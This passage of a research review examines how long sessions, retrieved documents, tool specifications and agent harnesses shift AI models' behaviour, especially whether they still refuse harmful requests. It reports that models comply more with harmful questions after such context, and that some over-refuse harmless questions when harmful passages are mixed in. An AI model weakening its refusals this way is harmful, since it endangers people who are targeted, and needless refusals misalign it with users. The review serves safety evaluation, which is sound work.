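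The gap also depended on the type of question. In six of the models with clear gaps, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user or its own nature, 0.61 for coding questions, about 0.4 for questions about experiences and other preferences, and only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?" The models still identified themselves correctly, but they changed in how freely they talked about their tastes and experiences.

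### A reminder that works too well

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the original tone with a reminder of about 78 tokens. They told the model in one sentence that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and included a short example of it answering a request with only a command. To check whether any short, tidy exchange would work as well, they tested placebos with the same structure but no mention of the model's identity. The results below are for Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

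| Text added to the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| Its instruction, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The reminder clearly worked better than the placebos, and its effect lasted for about a hundred further messages. But the reminder told models that they have no preferences, so when they then said they had none, this mainly showed that they follow instructions. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.88 for hedging after filler and 0.93 after the session, but 2.77 after the reminder. That is far more hedging than it did by default, so the reminder changed its manner instead of restoring it.

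The reminder was no better than a placebo, a set of unit conversions, at improving output format. The researchers chose the ten Claude Code sessions and the ten Codex sessions with the largest gaps, and gave Sonnet 5 four tasks that required an exact layout, none of which resembled the reminder's example. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of the time with nothing added, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions, and the difference between the last two is well within the noise. Any short, tidy exchange seems to get a model to follow a layout closely again, even if the exchange has nothing to do with the model's identity.

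Most of the failures were trivial ones in which Sonnet 5 gave the right content but wrapped it in code formatting. The test had no filler condition, so it can't show how many of the failures the sessions caused. In an earlier attempt with more emphatic instructions, the model passed all 900 trials, which suggests that stating a format clearly is at least as useful as any reminder about character.

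### The assistant's turns in the transcript

Unlike the polemic, the donated sessions contain many replies by an assistant, often brisk and in the first person, alongside files, error messages and the user's requests. A model that reads them has hundreds of examples of how the assistant has been talking, and it may continue in the same way.

Two results fit this explanation. An unrelated session worked as well as the original, as one would expect if the assistant's manner matters more than the subject. The size of the gap also differed between Claude Code and Codex sessions, whose assistants presumably write differently, though their users may differ too. But the explanation is incomplete, because meaningless filler accounted for most of the change from an empty context. That filler was also divided into turns, so a long conversation may make models less formal regardless of its content.

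One of the first three sessions was all document work, with no coding. Sonnet 4.5's gap there was 0.62, almost the same as in the main session, so the effect is evidently not limited to programming. But that session also had assistant turns. *The Assistant Axis*, which measured internal activity, found that models stayed close to their usual assistant state in much shorter coding chats.

A fair test of the effect of reading would remove the assistant's turns and present the same files and error messages as a single tool result. If the gap disappeared, the change in tone would be specific to long collaborations, and an agent that reads a 50,000-line repository in one go would be at little risk of it. Ding and colleagues did not run this test, so their results can't be applied directly to reading a codebase, let alone a book.

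### Is a favourite programming language a loss of character?

The scoring scale assumes that a model should disclaim preferences and has lost something if it has a favourite programming language, which is only one view of what an assistant should be like. "Python, because the feedback loop is instant" is short and useful, and many users would prefer it to a paragraph about not having favourites in the way humans do. Opus 4.1's low scores after filler show that a model can give committed answers by default, and for such a model a long disclaimer would be the departure from character.

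Some of the committed answers may be more accurate. One of the five questions asks whether the model has ever debugged a really frustrating problem. With the opening line removed, Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 on this question after filler and 0.00 after the main session, the widest gap possible. But that session consisted largely of debugging, and the assistant's turns recorded the model's part in it. Answering "yes" after that session is at least defensible, whereas after pages of filler it would be made up. A model's claim that it gets tired of helping with bugs is harder to defend, because nothing in a transcript shows that it gets tired. Both answers count as drift on the scale.

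The questions about relationships are more worrying. If several hours of shared work make a model more likely to tell a user that they are friends, or that it is conscious, some users will believe it. These questions had the largest average gap of any category, and a developer could reasonably want the answers to be the same at the end of a session as at the beginning, even if it doesn't mind the model's answers about Python changing.

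None of the 25 questions asks for advice, so the effect on advice about the loan is unknown. A model may drop its hedges only when it talks about itself, in which case its advice to the user with the brother would not change. If it also drops them when it gives advice, "it depends on whether you could manage without the money" may become "lend it to him". Opus 5 would be the obvious model to test first, by asking it about the loan and counting the conditions in each answer.

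## Do harmless documents weaken refusals in question answering?

Answering from vetted documents can make a model less safe than answering from memory. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models passages from Wikipedia. Most of the models answered more harmful questions than they did without documents, although 94.7% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer. Even one passage could increase the number of harmful questions a model answered.

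Unlike in the polemic case, the user here asks a harmful question, and the search finds benign passages that match it. The model should decline the request with or without the passages.

### Eleven models and five passages

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from existing test sets, in 16 categories such as malware, fraud and misinformation. For each question, they used a keyword search to pick five passages from about 20 million. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, so the five together would fill at least three printed pages.

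In one condition, the researchers told the model to use only its own knowledge. In another, they supplied the five passages and told it to use only those. Allowing both sources gave nearly the same results as the passages alone. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe passages | Passages with a harmful answer |
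|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
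| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Passages with a harmful answer had a much larger effect, but they were rare. About 947 of every 1,000 questions came with safe passages. Llama 3 8B would give unsafe answers to about 75 of those and about 17 of the other 53, so most of its unsafe answers would follow safe passages.

An and colleagues varied the number of passages and found that even one considerably changed some models' behaviour, and more tended to make it worse. The unsafe answers also covered more kinds of harm, with Llama 3 8B giving them in seven of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

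Some of the increase may be judging error. Llama Guard 2's labels matched another safety judge's on only 85% of answers, and it was given the question and the answer but not the passages. A summary of an encyclopedia article on a dangerous subject is harder to classify than a plain refusal. The categories also include legal and financial advice, where a sourced answer may do no harm. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system built on legal statutes might properly answer legal questions, even though their test counts those answers as violations.

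### How a safe passage can lead to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used the passages in ways their authors never intended, such as using an article on how to counter climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases, it added harmful information from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the passages.

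Some models often ignored that instruction even when the question was harmless. With five random passages, Phi-3 Medium correctly answered 28.8% of harmless factual questions, which it could only have done from memory. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it normally kept to the passages, but its unsafe answers rose as much as those of most other models. A general habit of answering from memory therefore can't explain the whole effect.

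An and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which mostly covers questions without documents. A request to combine information from several sources looks different from those questions, and relevant sources may make the topic seem acceptable. Once the model starts answering, it uses all the information it has. They did not test this explanation. They also never paired the harmful questions with irrelevant passages, so their results can't separate the effect of the documents' topic from the effect of having documents at all.

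### Four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) designed *RAG-Safety-Bench* to separate these causes. They used 346 harmful questions on subjects such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, each with an answer in a known Wikipedia article. Five open models received each question in four conditions: with no documents, with random harmless articles, with articles on the topic that did not contain the answer, and with the article that did. Another model checked that the articles in the third condition lacked the answer.

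The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic, no answer | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

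Three safety judges also rated each response, and the researchers counted it as harmful if at least two judges said it was. The rates were lower by this measure. Some of the correct answers that weren't labeled harmful probably should have been, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. In others, the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only.

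The article containing the answer produced the most harmful responses in every model, which fits An and colleagues' finding for passages with harmful answers. This is a practical problem because nobody had tampered with the articles. A company that loads an ordinary encyclopedia into its search system also loads some of these answers.

The effect of on-topic articles without the answer varied by model. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the rate of harmful responses returned to roughly the level without documents, or fell below it. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents, though still very low. Only Qwen's rate was much higher.

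However, Qwen's share of correct answers rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five more questions out of 346. Most of its extra harmful responses must therefore have contained something other than the reference answer. On one question about chemical weapons, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it wrote that they lacked the information but still gave a list of steps. With random articles, it wrote only that they lacked the information.

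### Unable or unwilling?

All five models behaved most safely when given random articles, but this is weak evidence that a harmless upload, such as a book about cars, leaves refusals intact. The prompt told the models to use only the documents supplied, and a model that follows that instruction can't answer a question about explosives from an article on climate change and birds, even if it wouldn't otherwise refuse.

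To measure this, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model sort refusals by whether they cited safety or a lack of information. Refusals for lack of information generally rose with on-topic articles, and rose further with random ones. Phi called one question about violent crime inappropriate when it had no documents, but when it was given articles about gardening, it apologised that they didn't mention the subject.

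Both replies are safe, but only the first shows that the model is unwilling to help. After giving the second, the model might still answer if the next search found a better article. A company that counted all refusals together could wrongly conclude that its documents had made the model more careful, when they had only lacked useful information. Human raters agreed with the sorting about 85% of the time. They usually disagreed when the model had apologised for lacking information and then answered anyway, which the raters didn't consider a refusal.

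Similarly, Gemma 7B's low rate of unsafe answers in An and colleagues' study was at least partly due to poor reading of the passages. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it refused 22.2% of the time, often because it wrongly concluded that the answer wasn't there. None of the other ten models refused more than 4.7% of the time.

Without documents, models also fail to answer some questions because they don't know the answers. The five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* answered only 4% to 10% of a set of harmless questions correctly from memory, but 82% to 92% when they had the relevant text. Some of the low scores on harmful questions without documents must therefore reflect ignorance, so the jump when the answer was supplied overstates how much refusals weakened. Comparing harmless and harmful questions when the text contains the answer gives a rough estimate of willingness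 to answer. Llama answered 87.8% of the harmless questions and 41.3% of the harmful ones, so it apparently still withheld about half of the harmful answers it could have given. Ministral answered 84.4% and 90.7%, which suggests it withheld almost none.

### An earlier test with longer documents

Results on an older benchmark suggest that length plays a larger role. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases in *LongSafety*, which is unrelated to a training set of the same name. Each case paired a text with an instruction designed to draw out an unsafe response, and the texts averaged 5,424 words. Workers found the texts by searching the web for terms such as "fraud" and "hate speech", so many were probably not benign.

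Lu and colleagues put the instruction before the text in one version and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without the text, each case had only one response, so it was easier to count as safe. If 90% of single responses are safe, as few as 81% of pairs may be safe, even if the text has no effect. The middle column below corrects for this by squaring the rates in the first.

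| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Expected for two independent responses | Safe, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring rule could explain most of Haiku's fall but far from all of Llama's or Qwen's. The figures in the first column may also be too high because some tasks asked for a summary or a rewrite, and a model with no text to work on may have been unable to give much of an answer, safe or unsafe.

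On a sample of 400 cases, Lu and colleagues compared three contexts of equal length: random words, text on some other safety issue, and the original text. All four models tested were least safe with the original text. The content made a considerable difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama 3.1 models had similar results in all three contexts, which suggests that most of their drop in safety came from having any long text at all.

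### Length, topic or task?

The model may behave less safely because the context is long, because the text is about a dangerous topic, or because the request has become a summarising task.

Length can't explain An and colleagues' result, since a single paragraph changed some models' behaviour. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test with random articles gives weaker support than it appears to for their conclusion that long context alone is not enough to make models unsafe. The models were told to use only the documents, which left them with nothing to answer from and would have hidden any harmful effect of length. The random contexts usually contained three articles of at most 12,000 characters each, or about 9,000 tokens in total, which is less than a tenth of the polemic's length. The condition with the most harmful responses had only one article, so the conditions differed in length as well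 as content.

That instruction may also explain why the studies disagree about Llama. Lu and colleagues joined the text to the prompt and left the model free to answer from memory, and even random words seemed to lower Llama's safety. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama 3.1 8B had to answer from the articles, and random articles nearly eliminated its harmful answers. Rerunning the random-article condition in *RAG-Safety-Bench* while allowing Llama to use its own knowledge would test this explanation.

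There is better evidence that topic matters, partly from Qwen's behaviour and Lu and colleagues' equal-length contexts. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, add an experiment on the words themselves. For each of two Qwen 2.5 models, they selected 50 harmful requests where a web page arguing against the harmful act had made the model more compliant. They then measured the probability that the model's reply would open with a refusal.

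| Page supplied | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Page arguing against the act | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same page with its topic words replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Page on another subject | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the topic words while keeping the warnings restored most of the refusals. The researchers chose cases that already showed the effect, so the table doesn't show how common the effect is. The table is good evidence that the topic words matter when the effect occurs, at least when a tool fetches the page, as in this experiment.

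The off-topic page result is also evidence against the task alone being enough to weaken refusals. The model still had to fetch a page and answer from it, but it mostly went back to refusing. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, that the fall in refusals they saw in small search agents was largely independent of what the search returned. But they varied how much the agents searched and how accurately, and both accurate and inaccurate searches can return pages on the right topic.

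The effect of a document's topic probably depends on the task. In Lu and colleagues' study, models gave safe responses to 46.3% of questions about a text, but to fewer than 30% of requests to summarise, rewrite, brainstorm or generate new material from one. The choice of tasks may also explain why Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a weaker effect of on-topic text than An and colleagues did. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's questions each ask for specific information that the on-topic articles lack, and they left out requests to write harmful content. An and colleagues included such requests, and almost any article on the subject provides material for a misleading speech.

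If topic is the main cause, the polemic shouldn't make a model much more willing to help the user get into their brother's bank account. A bank's guide to preventing account fraud would be riskier to upload, even though it is a more responsible document.

### When documents cause too many refusals

Retrieved documents can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a test called RAGRefuse, which pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. An ordinary web search could return such a mixture. Someone who asks how to choose a solvent might get two useful passages and one about making explosives.

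Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages and were most common for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Harmless passages alone had little effect on refusals. The result therefore applies to contaminated collections and gives no reason to think that harmless documents make a model overcautious.

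These figures are also hard to interpret because the model may have been unable to answer. The prompt restricted it to the passages, and each harmful passage replaced one that might have helped answer the question. Under the judge's instructions, a reply was an indirect refusal if it said the question couldn't be answered and then offered something else. Some of the 53.4% may therefore be accurate reports that the passages didn't cover the question.

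Missing information probably doesn't explain all the refusals of harmless questions. When Maskey and colleagues shifted Llama's internal activity along a direction that separated answered questions from refused ones, these refusals fell to 4.3%, even though the passages hadn't changed. However, a model pushed towards answering may just fill the gaps from memory, and the researchers measured whether Llama answered, not whether its answers were correct.

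### Newer and larger models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The strongest models in An and colleagues' study were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial or larger models, also from older generations. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

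Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* by putting openly harmful requests into contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. They counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the request. The average safety rate of 15 models fell only from 100% to 95%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Length alone evidently doesn't stop most of these models from refusing an openly harmful request, though the lenient scoring could hide partial compliance.

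The protection that comes from inability may be weaker in the newest models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that when a search tool declined to return results and explained why, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models became much more likely to admit that they couldn't answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead, and instructions in the system prompt worked better on them than instructions in the tool's reply. The test used unanswerable questions, not harmful ones. But if these models also turn to memory when their documents are irrelevant, they will decline a harmful question only if they are unwilling to answer it. Nobody appears to have tested them under the four conditions of *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

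## Do agents that browse, read files and handle email still refuse?

An agent can do harm by acting as well as by answering. If a user asks an agent to get into their brother's bank account, it might write to the bank in the brother's name. The request may also come late in a session, after the agent has read hundreds of thousands of tokens of other material.

### Harmful tasks with 200,000 tokens of padding

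In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how long contexts affect agents' refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social network. To make sure the models could do the tasks, the researchers chose the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call.

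They then added up to 200,000 tokens of one of four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles and textbooks related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. They placed the padding either before the request, as if the agent had already been working for a while, or after it. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the request.

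| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks, no padding | Refusals, longest padding | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | About 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly 10% to 20% | Higher near its 128,000-token limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 (up to 150,000 tokens) | Very high | Very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

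Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Grok's refusals fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section, which would leave them at about 40%.

These figures don't show the effect of a benign document, because the padding was random tokens, which are closer to the filler control. For the other kinds of padding, Hadeliya and colleagues report how much of each harmful task the agent completed, but not how often it refused. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Fiction may have weakened its refusals more than the other padding did, or may just have interfered less with its ability to do the tasks.

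The performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also declined more slowly when random tokens came before the request than when the same tokens came after it. A user who uploads a book and then asks for something harmful is in the first situation, where the decline was slower.

### Refusing or failing?

The collapse in performance makes the refusal rates hard to interpret. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 20. With padding, it refuses 40 and fails at the other 60 because it loses track of the task or calls the wrong tools. Its refusal rate has halved, but it no longer completes any harmful tasks. Grok may have been in roughly this state at 200,000 tokens, since it could no longer do harmless tasks either. The low refusal rate is still a concern for developers, because a model that handles long contexts better might refuse just as rarely and complete the harmful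 tasks.

The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is also ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to help rather than unwilling. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. Growing caution doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because when they increased the padding to 800,000 tokens, refusals fell again while performance kept getting worse.

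The refusal rate also doesn't measure when an agent refused. Some agents called at least one tool before declining, and for Grok, longer contexts made these late refusals a larger share of the total. A late refusal is usually more harmful from an agent than from a chatbot, because the agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email.

One remedy is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one of the same difficulty. *SEAM* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harm in 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it ran out of steps. At low effort, it carried out the harm in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks. The low-effort result is much better evidence of safety, despite the higher harm rate.

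### Agents that search Wikipedia or the web

Yu and colleagues tested agents that write their own queries and decide whether to search. They concluded that the loss of refusals is largely independent of what a search returns. The table shows how often these agents and the same models without tools refused 200 harmful questions from the XSTest test. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

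| Model | No tools | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96% | 68% | 84% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 97% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

On average, refusals fell from 97% without tools to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with the web. Safety prompts recovered about a third of the loss with Wikipedia and two fifths with the web, although Yu and colleagues conclude that they fail to prevent the decline. The prompts were unreliable, since they helped Gemma considerably on the web but didn't help Mistral at all.

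These are small models, and larger ones seem to do better. In a separate test on the same questions, the gap between a Wikipedia agent and the bare model shrank from 31 percentage points for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion weights) to 6 points for the largest (27 billion). On a second benchmark, SafeArena, the largest model still had a gap of 21 points. But SafeArena's tasks are for web agents, so the bare model might have declined some of them because it had no tools to do them.

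To find out what caused the decline, Yu and colleagues varied how much Llama read. One Wikipedia document noticeably lowered refusals, and up to ten documents for each of four searches lowered them only slightly more. Improving the search queries nearly tripled the share of relevant documents found on a separate test but didn't reduce refusals further.

Neither the amount of text nor the accuracy of the search therefore explains most of the decline, though the topic of the documents might. The study also didn't test an agent that had its tools and instructions but read nothing, so the tools and instructions themselves could have lowered refusals.

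### The refusal direction

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested the set-up by itself. They used the refusal direction, an activation direction that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusals in 2024. To find it, researchers record a model's internal numbers as it finishes reading many harmful requests and many harmless ones. They average each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The score of a new request is its position along the resulting direction:

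*score = (activity · direction) / length of the direction*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Real models have thousands of internal numbers at each layer, but suppose a model had only two, averaging (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A request that produced (4, 3) would score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless one 2.8, so this request would be closer to the harmless average.

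Pan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 400 harmful requests as a harmless request about the same situation. They used 70% of the pairs to find the direction and the rest to test how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

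The researchers added the parts of an agent's context one at a time, ending with the tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs in a structured data format.

| What the model read besides the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt only | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
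| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, with specifications in made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| No tools, but a context of similar length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The specifications caused the largest drop in all three models, and length alone had little effect. Their format mattered more than their meaning. Rewriting the specifications as plain text restored most of the separation, while replacing their words with nonsense in the same format barely helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate this format with taking action.

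Llama's behaviour changed even more than its scores. It refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% with the full agent context. To test whether the format was a cause, the researchers subtracted the format's average effect from Llama's internal activity while leaving the text unchanged. In that test, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the output unusable.

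This is good evidence that the format contributes to the problem, at least in Llama. The refusal direction may not fully explain the problem, though. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavior Beyond Text* that five open models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Restoring activity along the refusal direction to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models. When it did prevent one, the model usually made no call at all.

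### Checking the request first

Pan and colleagues' remedy, SafeKeep, separates deciding whether to help from doing the task. The model first reads the request, with the tools described in plain text, and classifies it as safe or unsafe to carry out. If it is safe, the ordinary agent takes over with the usual tool specifications. If it is unsafe, the software blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a refusal.

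The check with plain-text specifications raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and a Gemini model. With structured specifications, the same check reached only 45.0%, so the plain text accounted for much of the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception and refused more harmful tasks with the structured version.

SafeKeep also seems to make the agent worse at handling harmless requests, even though average accuracy rose from 60.9% to 79.6% on a test split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. If refusing a harmful request counts as correct, these figures imply that correct handling of harmless requests fell from about 98% to about 89%. An assistant that mishandles one harmless request in nine would annoy its users, though a developer might accept that rate for an agent that can move money.

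### Does it matter what the tool returns?

Agents can become less likely to refuse before they read anything. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful AgentHarm requests in several set-ups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in ordinary conversation and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent. When it could also see the tools but was told to reply in prose, it refused 55%. When it was told to act, it refused 10%.

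Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from a difference in scoring, because a judge rated the conversations, while software checked for harmful tool calls when the tools were visible. Still, in both this study and Pan and colleagues', showing a model tools had a large effect and calling it an agent had little.

Refusal rates fall less in newer commercial models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. With tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 25.5% of requests, up from 20.8% without them, and GPT-5.4 failed to refuse 16.8%, up from 14.6%. The failure rate rose in every model, by 5.7 points on average.

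Takehi and colleagues also tested a fake zoom tool that returned the original image. The failure rate was 34.2% with one version and 34.0% with the other. Using a tool can evidently weaken refusals even when it gives the agent no new information.

They think tool results bury the harmful request, and point out that failures rose with the number of tool calls. That is weak evidence, because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is already going to help will probably make more. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6%. A developer could easily do this, but most of the failures would remain.

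These experiments support part of Yu and colleagues' claim, since refusals can fall without any retrieved text. But the content of that text can still matter when a model has tools, as Nawal and colleagues found with off-topic pages. Having tools probably lowers refusals, and reading a page on the topic of the request can lower them further.

### Science agents

Researchers often build an agent by putting an existing model inside a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and decides when to call it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five scientific harnesses, asking each combination 50 openly harmful chemistry questions. The table shows the average refusal rate over three runs.

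| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 46.0% |
| CACTUS | 82.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 58.0% |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Biomni | 78.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| STELLA | 95.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| DrugAgent | 18.7% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 8.7% |

All five harnesses lowered refusals in the three older models, though some only slightly. Three of the harnesses raised refusals in GPT-6-Luna, so a developer can't predict how a harness will affect a new model from how it affected an earlier one.

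A low refusal rate did not always mean many harmful answers. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the questions in at least one of three tries. This rose to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent almost never refused, yet it gave harmful answers to only 4% of the questions, the same as without a harness. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by looking for key phrases, so replies not counted as refusals could still have been incomplete, evasive or wrong. Only versions of GPT-5.5 judged whether answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work.

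Nobody knows which part of a harness makes models refuse less. Lee and colleagues tried disabling tools, but only in a test where an automated attacker kept rewording the questions. GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of the questions without a harness, 56% in the full Biomni harness and 60% in Biomni with its tools disabled. If tool specifications were the main cause, disabling the tools should have removed most of the increase. The instructions or the repeated calls to the model may matter as much as the tool specifications in these systems, at least when someone is attacking them.

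### Codebases

Ding and colleagues' coding sessions changed how some models talked about themselves, but the study did not test refusals of harmful requests. Most safety research on coding agents concerns attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), for example, studies repositories that an attacker has altered. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) finds that a model's refusal of a direct harmful request did not predict whether it would refuse when the same kind of content was part of a larger programming job.

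There appears to be no controlled study of whether reading a harmless repository changes what an agent later refuses. The closest evidence comes from Hadeliya and colleagues' tests with padding, but they note that real contexts may consist of code or tool logs, which they didn't test. Code might have less effect than a book because it seldom resembles a harmful request. But a security company's repository may contain a lot of harmless text about break-ins, and the retrieval experiments suggest that such text is riskier than the code for a payroll program.

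### Email

No controlled study of refusals after reading benign email appears to exist either. *AgentPhishing* (2026) gives agents an email's sender, subject, text and links, then checks whether they click a link, hand over information or draft an unsafe reply. Every dangerous email comes from someone trying to deceive the agent, so the test can't show whether reading a thousand ordinary messages would make the agent more willing to help its own user do harm.

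Email could affect an agent's refusals in ways that web pages don't. An inbox consists largely of people asking for things and other people agreeing. None of those requests is aimed at the model, but reading many such exchanges might lead it to treat compliance as normal. If the inbox's owner declines most requests, the agent might instead refuse too much.

Parts of the missing experiment already exist. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gives an agent the same web page with either a harmful request or a request for a summary, so only the task differs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent remembers a safety condition after a long, harmless conversation. In one case, a user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it. After 84 messages on subjects such as the literature of Kyoto, the user returns to the task and either repeats the condition or leaves the agent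 to recall it. This tests memory for an instruction, not refusal, but the same comparison would work with an inbox.

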